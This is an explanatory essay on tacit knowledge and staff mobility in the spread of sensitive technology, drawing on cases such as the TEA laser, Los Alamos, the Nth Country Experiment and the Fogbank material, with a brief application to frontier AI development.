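# Tacit knowledge and staff mobility as channels for the spread of sensitive technology

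## Tacit knowledge, and why guarding a site does not guard a skill

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Sociologists of science used the idea to explain why one laboratory often cannot repeat what another has done. Students of nuclear proliferation took it up to ask whether a state or company that guards a sensitive technology has also guarded the ability to make it work. Facility controls, such as guards, access rules, inspections, material accounting and computer security, protect a site. But the people who work there can take what they learn with them when they resign, join a rival or emigrate. This movement, called staff mobility, has played a part in the spread of uranium enrichment, and the question now arises whether it could also spread advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

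Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put in words, drawings, equations or code, and that somebody else can then copy without its author. MacKenzie, in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, says that explicit knowledge can be passed on by impersonal means, in a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge cannot, or not effectively, because nobody has formulated it completely, and the definition leaves open whether anybody could. The stock example is riding a bicycle. Most adults can do it but would find it impossible to write down how, so a parent shows a child what to do and lets the child practise despite the falls.

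The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (weapons of mass destruction) recounts Polanyi's political purpose. He believed that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had endangered the freedom of science, and he opposed the British scientists who wanted the state to plan research. In his view, the knowledge that made science work was personal, so the state could never possess it and ought to leave scientists to run their own affairs. A government that wants to keep a technology secret has the same difficulty, since it cannot lock up something that exists only as an ability of its employees.

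### The TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) gave Polanyi's philosophical point an empirical footing by following one device from laboratory to laboratory. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. Gas at that pressure tends to break down in an arc, but a laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 and kept the result secret until announcing it in 1970. The device suited a study of copying because the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, most of it was standard in any laser laboratory, and somebody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Success was also easy to recognise, since a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

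In the summer of 1971 Collins looked for British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, asking each one he found to name others. He found seven. As a check he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications and searched the literature for citations, but found no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He then compared where each group had got its information with whether its laser worked.

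Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports. Several had tried, and papers citing the original article were appearing at about thirteen a quarter. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had moved staff to or from one. Four of the twelve links he mapped involved a long stay. Two people described failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

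Vague articles were only part of the trouble, because the builders themselves did not know which features mattered. The clearest example, from the Physics Today interview, is the wire that joins a capacitor to an electrode. A circuit diagram shows the connection but not how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the long lead then had too much inductance (opposition to a change in current) for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor up beside the electrode, without needing to know why. Written information could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and one group that tried could not overcome the difficulties. Another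 British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Laboratories also concealed some of what they knew. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Visitors to other laboratories got truthful answers to their questions, but their hosts did not volunteer information the visitors had not thought to ask for.

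In the 2021 interview he said that nobody could make the laser work without having spent time in a laboratory that had one. He was more careful in the original paper, where he counted telephone calls as contact and allowed that a group might reinvent the device without reading anything. He also mentioned an unusually detailed later article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group was trying to build a laser from it when he wrote, and had begun by telephoning the article's authors. He acknowledged that he had picked a new and experimental field in which tacit skill would be easy to see. His study covered seven laboratories and one kind of laser, so it cannot show how much of the knowledge in other fields is tacit.

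### How researchers infer a skill that nobody can state

One way to detect tacit knowledge is to watch or interview experts and find that they make reliable judgements they cannot state as rules. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, did this with physicists in Glasgow who were measuring the Q of a sapphire crystal, which is higher the more slowly the crystal stops vibrating. The crystal hung in a loop of thread that needed a trace of grease. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. After one slightly low reading, an experimenter blamed the grease because the band it had left on the crystal looked a little thin to him, but he could give no measure of the right amount. Nuclear weapons designers describe their own judgement in much the same terms.

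The other way is to find that people who have only the documents fail to reproduce the thing. Most of the laser evidence is of this kind. But an attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to unwritten skill, such as a clumsy copier, the wrong equipment or a poor specimen.

The sapphire case shows how hard these causes are to tell apart. For about twenty years a group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 400 million at room temperature, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. Western physicists could suspect that the readings were wrong or that the Russians had special crystals, and the Russians did nothing to rule out the second possibility. In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow and left a crystal behind. The Glasgow group tried twenty different suspensions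 over three weeks and reached only about 20 million. This looked like missing skill until the Moscow physicist checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said.

He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a further week's work the group measured more than 100 million. They then got a similar result from an American-grown sample. The American crystal matters most here because it rules out the special Russian specimen as an explanation. A member of the Glasgow team who had been there for the visits soon repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

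Few cases have a control good enough to isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. After the Second World War, Britain took five years to copy the American atomic bomb, longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. MacKenzie counts this as evidence for the role of tacit knowledge, but he also records two other factors that may have slowed the work. Other British organisations were slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had fewer resources to put into fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb.

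Even a clean failure does not prove that the missing knowledge could not be written down. Collins sorts the knowledge that scientists pass on in person into five kinds. The simplest is a trick that its owner has kept back or had no room to print. The second is missed because the two sides focus on different variables, and neither thinks to raise it. The third has to be shown or pointed at. The fourth consists of habits that a visitor picks up without either party noticing that they matter. The fifth covers abilities such as forming an acceptable sentence in one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how and acquire only by long apprenticeship. The distinction matters for containing a technology because a withheld trick can spread for good once somebody writes it down, while an ability of the fifth kind has to be taught again to every learner.

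He found that none of that last kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of science. In a 2010 book, which Taber reviewed, he argued that a significant part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to individuals. If so, an expert who moves to a place with a very different scientific culture may be able to do less there than at home.

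### Skills that turned into machines

How much of a technology is tacit also changes with time. The cyclotron accelerates charged particles along a widening spiral between the poles of a magnet. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley published many papers on it in the 1930s, but Dennis writes that early builders elsewhere often could not make one without access to one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron in Washington. Berkeley Lab (2001) quotes two historians, J. L. Heilbron and Robert Seidel, who reckoned that a week of work on a Berkeley machine was worth six months with the blueprints.

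Almost every cyclotron laboratory that existed in 1939 had a direct tie to Berkeley, according to Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School*. This is the institution's own account, and the ties may partly reflect its prestige. Prestige is a weaker explanation in the case of Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who tried to manage alone, got his magnet design wrong and needed Berkeley's help. Japanese physicists copied what they had seen at Berkeley, including the makeshift repairs, perhaps because they could not tell which details mattered.

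Meanwhile, Berkeley's craft was becoming standard procedure. The early staff sealed the vacuum chamber with wax, which cracked, and they spent hours and sometimes days hunting for leaks. Rubber gaskets removed much of that work. Robert Wilson's calculations made the machine's behaviour much less mysterious, and William Brobeck, a mechanical engineer, introduced engineering standards after finding that the staff had never heard of preventive maintenance. Dennis notes that a firm can now buy a synchrotron, a sophisticated accelerator, for making computer chips.

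He tells a similar story about the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA many times. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Laboratories now buy a PCR machine and train their staff to use it, and nobody needs to have studied with Kary Mullis, its inventor.

Collins describes four routes from craft to routine. People who work together show each other what had not been obvious; researchers come to understand why a trick works and can then write it down; the skill spreads, still unstated, until much of the field has it; or somebody packages the procedure in a "turnkey" device. Only packaging lets newcomers skip the skill, and they can then use the machine but not make one. In the laser study, one British laboratory bought a finished TEA laser after failing to build one. When a sensitive technology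 is packaged, the problem shifts from the people with the skill to the devices on sale.

### Objects, documents and people

Technology spreads through objects (machines, parts and materials), documents (drawings, papers, data and code) and people. Documents hold the explicit knowledge, while people carry the tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe as embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams.

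Facility controls can protect objects and documents while they are on the site. A guard can search a bag, an inspector can check the uranium against the records, and an administrator can log who copies a file. Documents are harder to protect than objects because a thief can take a copy and leave the original, and nobody can withdraw what has already been published. The controls also govern which people come in, what they may handle and what they may carry out, but not what they remember or have learned to do.

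Visitors to the laser laboratories worked under a mild version of this arrangement. Collins suggests that an unspoken etiquette let them use their memories but not a camera. The British scientists at Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory, had a stricter agreement with the Americans, under which they left the written records behind. At home they helped compile a working manual from memory, although one of them, the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, had also taken papers. MacKenzie shows that the team could list the bomb's components and explain its principle very clearly, but its members had not worked on everything and knew much less about how to make the parts.

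Uranium enrichment involves all three carriers. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent, and weapons need far more. A gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine, separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators link many in a cascade to reach the level they want. Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded in 1971, enriches uranium this way. Dennis writes that, if news reports can be trusted, Pakistan appears to have gained its knowledge of enrichment through A. Q. Khan's work there.

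*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how Iran's engineers had the materials and plenty of information about centrifuges, but still lost a number of machines because the technicians who assembled them lacked a simple working habit. The engineers found the cause themselves, which Carrigan estimates took weeks of work. This fits Dennis's view that a shortage of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it. Carrigan concludes that governments should watch the spread of expertise as closely as they watch materials, since people with the knowledge can make more of the materials.

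Advanced AI can also spread through objects, files and people. The chips that supply compute, the computing power used to train and run models, can be moved. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be copied, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Researchers carry the knowledge of how to train the next one. Some proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would create a sole laboratory, an international institution that alone may develop AI above a set level of capability or compute. It could put its chips and weights under the strictest facility controls, but its researchers could still leave unless another rule bound them.

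## What weapons designers know that documents do not carry

The founders of Los Alamos expected designing an atomic bomb to be a small job. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory, wrote that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned for 43 people, five of them secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only a little. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000 people.

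MacKenzie and Spinardi treat this growth as evidence that knowing the physics of a bomb is far from enough to make one. In April 1943 Robert Serber explained the principle to the first recruits in some detail over five lectures, and the theorist Eugene Wigner had assured his friend Edward Teller that building a bomb would be easy once the plutonium arrived. But the practical work kept growing. The staff thought they could buy a gun from the military for the simpler of the two bomb designs, but no existing gun would do, and they had to develop most of one themselves. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from a reactor behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied. They dropped the design they had planned for it and moved into a branch of physics that most of them knew less well. By one account, their work there was too formal and mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, a British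 expert on fluid motion, supplied the simple physical intuition they lacked.

Some of the growth in staff had more ordinary causes. The managers decided to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors, which required more people. The surprise about reactor plutonium came from a gap in explicit knowledge, which a measurement filled. The physicists may also have needed only information already in metallurgists' and engineers' handbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt this, but they admit that historians of the project had not examined the record with that question in mind. Dennis points out that the first designers also had older skills. Amateur radio was the common hobby of technically minded American men between the wars, so many physicists could solder, find the fault in a vacuum tube and read a circuit diagram before they reached a laboratory.

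### What designers mean by judgement

By the late 1980s weapons design had become routine enough that some designers called it dull. Computers did the calculations that a group of women, mostly wives of the scientists, had once done at Los Alamos on hand-operated calculators. If written knowledge could ever be enough to design a weapon, it should have been enough by then. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos or at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in California in 1952. They asked only about unclassified matters, so they learned how designers work but not what the weapons contain.

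The designers worked with simulation programs, which they called codes, of 100,000 to a million lines. Most of the physics in them was standard and undisputed. But the designers said they could not write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them, and that even the newest codes left out major pieces of physics. By one estimate, a code accounted for 95 per cent of what happened at best, and sometimes only 50 per cent. Theory also could not supply the values of some quantities in the equations, so designers estimated these from nuclear tests. After a test, they compared the measurements with the prediction and adjusted the code to fit. They did not use a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests.

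Predictions almost never came out exactly right. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the yield, the energy released by the explosion, came within 25 per cent of it. The margin is this wide partly because yields are hard to measure and partly because a test reveals so little. The explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, and the device would not work with instruments in the places that matter most. Most of the data add up everything that happened over a short time, so several different models may fit the same result. One designer worried that a model could look right in the cases they had tried and be completely wrong in others, without anybody knowing which. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were meant to check the understanding behind the codes rather than to try out a weapon.

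The interviewees used the word "judgement" for what filled the gap between code and weapon. They meant a feel for what will work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much it matters that a weapon has aged, become cold or been manufactured slightly differently. One designer, who had the clearance, the knowledge and a reason to do it, tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". This was only one man's attempt, but it is closer to a direct test of whether the knowledge can be written down than most of the evidence on tacit skill.

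New designers, even those with a good background in physics, took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Dennis also estimates that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer takes roughly ten years, and writes that the United States had only 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War. That figure may be too low for the peak, but the other estimates are also below 100. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees put the number of good designers at about 50 in the late 1980s and 80 at its peak, around 1976. Another counted some 70 at the two laboratories together in the late 1980s.

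Weapons designers held this knowledge collectively. Younger designers took their computer output to senior colleagues who had seen many tests, and other designers reviewed every design at length before it went into production. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule and that he had seen men in tears over the decision on theirs. A designer who left for another country would therefore take his own experience but lose the colleagues who used to catch his mistakes.

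The factories needed judgement too. Parts picked up nicks and scratches, and it cost too much to throw them all away or test each one, so the plants reported the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. In one manufacturing step, workers judged a metal surface by eye because no instrument did it as well. Someone from the weapons programme, quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi, conceded that the documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical product, and that people in the plants learned to make up for what was missing.

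Designers had an interest in stressing the importance of their own judgement. Many of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing, and tests would be hard to defend if the computer codes were good enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and that the computer specialists did not claim the codes were sufficient, although they might have gained by doing so. A more serious limit on this evidence is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons, which work close to the point where a small change makes them fail. Everyone involved agrees that such weapons need experienced judgement. Larger and simpler weapons are more forgiving, and the interviews are much less conclusive about them.

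### The Soviet, British and Livermore programmes

The first bombs of other programmes were simpler, so they make a better test. Nobody from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, joined the Soviet effort, but its leader, Yuli Khariton, had documents. In the second half of 1945, he and a few trusted colleagues received a fairly detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, which Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence. They were already working on their own design but thought it safer to copy the American one.

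The Soviet copy of the American bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original. When Khariton named 70 people for the new design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, and in the end he needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The worst difficulties were in engineering. The scientists knew little about industrial production, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy. The finished device was very close to the American one but not identical.

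The need to build an atomic industry to produce plutonium could also explain the four years, and nobody can say how long the design would have taken if the Soviet Union had already had the material. The repeated experiments are also ambiguous evidence of missing skill, since a team working from a spy's papers has good reason to check them. The papers did save effort by giving the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

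When Britain began copying the American atomic bomb in 1947, it could draw on more than twenty British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, several in central roles, as well as their manual and Fuchs's papers. In 1944 the British had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. Staff had to work out again how to make and handle many of the parts, and production workers sometimes had to practise newly invented techniques.

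But not all of the knowledge the British had to recreate was tacit. Detailed numerical results had stayed at Los Alamos, and a few sheets of figures would have saved the British from repeating the experiments. Some of the five years also went into designing a bomb that nobody had built before. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. They decided to finish the assembly in flight, then worried about an accident while doing so, and in September 1950 William Penney, who led the project, reluctantly altered the design. The team altered it again in 1951.

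Dennis concludes from the cases of both countries that tacit knowledge was reinvented more than it was transferred. That seems too strong for Britain, because the returning scientists brought home knowledge of their own work, though this left out much of the metallurgy. People who move know mainly what they worked on, which in a large laboratory is a small share of the whole.

The Livermore case avoids some of these complications, because the laboratory could use the American stock of fissile material, and staff with the right clearance could read the diagrams and data that Los Alamos had produced. But it had few experienced people. Its core was a group of about forty from Berkeley, about half of them recent physics PhDs, and Teller, its founder, had spent the war mainly on ideas for a hydrogen bomb rather than on the practical design of an atomic one. Los Alamos gave some technical help,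 but its staff resented Teller's criticism of them, which made face-to-face work difficult.

Livermore's first test, on 31 March 1953, failed so badly that it left the tower under the device standing. The second test, on 11 April, also fizzled. A year later the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test gave less than a tenth of the expected yield, and Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

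Dennis uses these failures to show that trained people with full access to classified information can still find it hard to make a weapon. But Livermore had decided not to copy an existing design. Its first two devices used an unfamiliar core material, partly in the hope of making weapons smaller, and an experienced team might have failed with it too. The failures suggest that reading the papers did not prepare newcomers to depart from a proven design, but the example doesn't show whether the same people could have copied one.

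MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the record abroad seems to count against their argument. As far as they could find out, every other country's first test worked, in most cases without much contact with people who had done it before. But they note that each of these programmes seems to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project and, where the details are known, struggled more with practical engineering than with physics. China took about nine years. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers sent to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak", and found useful data in papers that two of them had incompletely shredded before leaving in 1960. Pakistan also took several years, reportedly despite having a proven Chinese design. The first-time successes may partly reflect caution, because a government that has spent a fortune on its first few kilograms of fissile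 material will not want to risk it on an early test.

These durations do not show how long design takes, because every programme except Livermore's had to produce its own fissile material at the same time, and the programmes differed in money, urgency and equipment. The move from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb also fits the pattern poorly. Three of the four countries that followed the United States made that move faster than the Americans had, and the interviewees had more confidence in written knowledge for that step. By then, though, each of those countries had an experienced weapons laboratory.

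### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore itself produced the best evidence on the other side. In the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country", whichever state might get the bomb next, and in 1964 the laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb from public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that obtains and publishes government records, has collected the project's declassified papers, which are heavily redacted.

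David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began working half-time on the Nth Country Experiment in May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army officer with a new doctorate in low-temperature physics, joined them full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had worked on weapons, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden had crammed for his interview at the laboratory and found it odd that the interviewer did not seem to care how little he knew. They spent about three man-years on the project, almost half of it writing up their work.

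*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) sets out the rules. James Frank was a veteran Livermore designer who handled the group's technical questions. The three could use only unclassified information. They could request calculations or experiments, but only in writing, from a committee of laboratory staff who stood in for the support teams a real country would have. Frank later explained in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) that the writing requirement was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Dobson and Selden kept a record of anything that might have slipped through. It included open days at the laboratory, a chance remark about thermonuclear weapons, and an unusual paperweight that made them speculate because they had seen it on a colleague's desk. They thought very little of this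 had helped.

In December 1966 the three submitted a full design. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime types, the one the Americans dropped on Nagasaki, because it had more potential for later development and they found it a more appealing problem. They believed they could have finished the other much sooner, and F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, remarked that a government might care more about quick results. Like Oppenheimer, the three underestimated the time, and they wrote that they would have handed in an earlier version if they had known how long the last stage would take.

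Nobody built the device. In April 1967 the laboratory gave it a "hypothetical test", in which Livermore staff calculated how it would have performed. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department notice from the time also called the design workable. In their review, Eby and Germain used codes that the three designers did not have, and the results disagreed with the designers' predictions. The reviewers thought that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted because it was so sensitive to assumptions. The designers believed that their bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one, though they added that more study might change their minds. Their view is hard to reconcile with MacKenzie and Spinardi's finding that written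 knowledge is more useful for hydrogen bombs.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limit on the spread of nuclear weapons was always fissile material, not know-how. The experiment does count against any claim that a first design requires a ten-year apprenticeship. Three able physicists with a good library produced a design part-time, helped by knowing that a bomb was possible and by twenty years of published physics. But Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and when asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not.

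A good design does not show that its designers could have built the device. One rule was to assume that any material could be fabricated in any shape. In the 1969 account, Frank said the laboratory had excluded engineering and fabrication problems, which had taken the Soviet and British teams so much time. The National Security Archive, drawing on later interviews, reports that the design apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device. That detail could have shortened the engineering and fabrication work, but probably would not have eliminated it.

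Dobson and Selden did not know whether their design would work until Livermore told them. Livermore could judge it because it had designers with years of experience and codes that, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees, rested on past tests. An Nth country would lack both, and would have to trust the drawings or use some of its scarce material to find out whether the design worked.

In one respect the paper exercise was harder than a real programme. Frank noted that the three missed the benefit of explaining and defending their ideas to equally talented colleagues with different backgrounds. The designers added that if they had helped build the device, they would have learned from the construction and could have changed the design as they went. Because they did not build it, we cannot know from the experiment how long they would have needed to turn the drawings into a bomb, or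 how many other people it would have taken. One cost estimate in the summary report allowed for several hundred people to produce the plutonium alone.

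## Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

If making a weapon depends on the experience of a small number of people, the ability to make it could die with them. Most writers on nuclear strategy have assumed that it cannot. MacKenzie and Spinardi question this view, quoting a group of prominent American defence scholars who declared that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished." They agree that the scholars would be right if a weapon needed only explicit knowledge, because much of that has been published over fifty years and cannot be withdrawn. They would count nuclear weapons as uninvented if nobody with the needed skill remained, so that anyone who wanted one had to invent it again.

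Their argument runs as follows.

1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit skill as well as written knowledge.
2. People gain that skill only through practice, usually alongside somebody who already has it.
3. If design and production stop for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people with the skill die without passing it on.
4. After that, engineers could not make a nuclear weapon just by copying the drawings and objects left behind. They would have to reinvent it.

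MacKenzie and Spinardi give the figure of two generations only as an illustration and do not derive it. Their precedent is the chipping of flint tools, a skill that industrial societies lost long ago. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered it, but they had no instructions and cannot be sure that they work as Stone Age people did.

Even if nuclear weapons were uninvented in this sense, a determined state could still reinvent the bomb, at some of the cost and delay of the first time. It would also know from the start that a bomb can work, which is a bigger advantage than it may seem. In the years after the war, many people in France thought a bomb was too ambitious for any country but a superpower. Britain's test in 1952 undermined that belief, and in 1954 the French government committed itself to a programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that useful skills might come from other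 industries, and that somebody might find a simpler route to a crude weapon, but they think the delay would still be worth having. If a state also had to produce its fissile material afresh, other governments might detect the effort before it succeeded.

### Skill divided among many specialties

Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos National Laboratory replied to this argument in 2007. He argued that weapons skill is easier to lose because it is spread over many specialties, but that it also changes as staff take up new work, such as monitoring ageing warheads, and that this change helps preserve it. He made an exception for the closure of all weapons work.

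Nuclear weapons are said to depend on tacit skill, which factory workers need as well as designers. A country can therefore lose the ability to make a particular warhead when one small group retires, even if every other group is at full strength. This could happen well before two generations have passed. The risk applies mainly to refined warheads, since a state willing to accept a cruder weapon could perhaps work around a missing specialty.

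MacKenzie and Spinardi claim that skill passes only through practice, by which they mean designing, building and testing weapons. If looking after old warheads also trains people, as Sims's point about new work suggests, the skill would not start to die out when new design ended, but only if all weapons work stopped.

But skills that change to suit new work may no longer suit the old work. Someone who has spent thirty years judging whether old warheads are sound has not necessarily learned to design a new one. The United States has been finding out how much this matters since it stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

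### Stewardship without tests

In July 1992 Congress approved a halt to testing, and within months the money for underground tests had gone. Experimental assemblies in the Nevada desert were left unfinished. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years observing weapons staff at Los Alamos, describes stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced the old cycle of designing, testing and refining. The laboratories received several billion dollars a year for computer simulation and for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Every year they had to certify that all seven types of warhead then in the arsenal would still work.

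Stewardship gave physicists new problems to learn on, much as Sims says. Gusterson (2005) calls this the "virtual" period of weapons science. The problems included working out what laser fusion experiments could reveal about ageing weapons, reinterpreting test data from the 1950s and 1960s, and turning old two-dimensional codes into three-dimensional ones for a new kind of supercomputer. But in a quotation on the commentary site Foreign Policy In Focus, Masco, another scholar of Los Alamos, describes the original hope for the programme as putting bombs and bomb makers' knowledge into "a deep freeze at 1992 levels", to thaw in an emergency.

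Some staff thought the freeze was failing. One senior engineer worried that younger colleagues who had never worked at the Nevada site might be unable to carry out a test if somebody asked them to, and he asked the anthropologist how to save a dying culture. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* nevertheless calls the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" after nearly fifteen years without a test. Many of the most experienced designers had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal, and Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories meant to certify without testing.

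The paper comes from Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, so it is not an independent assessment. The absence of a public challenge shows that people trusted the laboratories, but not that the staff could still do what they had done in 1992. Nuclear tests used to show whether a design worked, whatever its designers believed. Without them, a laboratory could lose some of its skill and not notice.

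In 1958 the United States began a voluntary halt to testing that lasted three years. Interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff increasingly trusted their computer codes, especially younger staff after some senior colleagues had left. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that designers had severely underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the arsenal. Some designers feared a repeat after testing stopped again in 1992. At a 1993 meeting to mark the fiftieth anniversary of Los Alamos, one of them predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons. Someone also suggested that, without tests, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons, and no objection appears in the record of the meeting.

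Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, warned that the United States might "plausibly forget" how to make nuclear weapons before it agreed to give them up. Buffett, an Air Force nurse who wrote the paper as a student at the Air War College, found that neither working conditions nor record-keeping at Livermore helped staff to pass on tacit skill. She was wrong to say that the government had not recognised the problem. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists several official studies of weapons management and expertise from the late 1990s, and one purpose of stewardship was to maintain tacit skill.

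The know-how for nuclear testing is easier to assess, because the government set a target for it. In 1993 President Clinton required the Department of Energy to remain able to hold an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a decision to test. Staff at the Nevada site practised the procedures and kept a list of retired people they could call on. But Ritchie, who studies nuclear politics at the University of York, cites a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory which concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired associate director of Los Alamos said that the whole process would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed". An Air Force officer, Geoffrey Steeves, counted fifteen specialties that a test would need, from containment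 to nuclear chemistry.

The Department of Energy was more optimistic. In 2017 it estimated that a simple test with waivers would take six to ten months to prepare, a fully instrumented test 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability five years. A simple test might show that a warhead explodes, but designers would learn much less from it than from an instrumented one. Even by these estimates, the kind of test that once trained designers would take years to arrange, despite almost three decades of paying people to stay ready.

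### Fogbank

The best-known case of a lost skill concerns Fogbank, the codename of a classified material. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency that runs the weapons complex, needed it to refurbish the W76, a warhead for the Trident missiles that American submarines carry. The agency had last made Fogbank in the 1980s.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the work in 2009. According to a passage quoted by Fox News, NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Another passage, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, put the resulting cost overruns at $69 million. The refurbishment also fell more than a year behind, which caused logistical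 trouble for the Navy. The cost figure may not be exact, since GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* also criticised the agency for having no consistent way of setting a cost baseline for the W76 programme.

A journalist took the delay as a sign that expertise was being lost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disagreed, arguing that the auditors had shown only that the agency managed the work badly. The auditors did find that NNSA had identified Fogbank as a high risk and planned for it, then failed to manage the risk effectively. But both explanations can be true, because better management could have avoided some of the delay, and the risk would not have existed if people who could make the material had still worked there.

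Fogbank supports Sims's point that divided skill is easier to lose. The knowledge was lost in about twenty years, less than a working life, while the government was spending billions to maintain the rest of the enterprise. Stewardship had kept many physicists busy, but apparently no continuing job used this process. Fogbank is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Some of what went missing was explicit knowledge that nobody had written down or kept, and better records might have prevented much of the trouble. The loss also made the refurbishment slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

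### Taking a whole system apart

Losing one material did not disarm the United States, because everything else its arsenal depended on was still in place. Ritchie therefore treats a nuclear arsenal as a system with four parts: materials, competence, institutions, and the shared beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as these parts decay and the links between them break.

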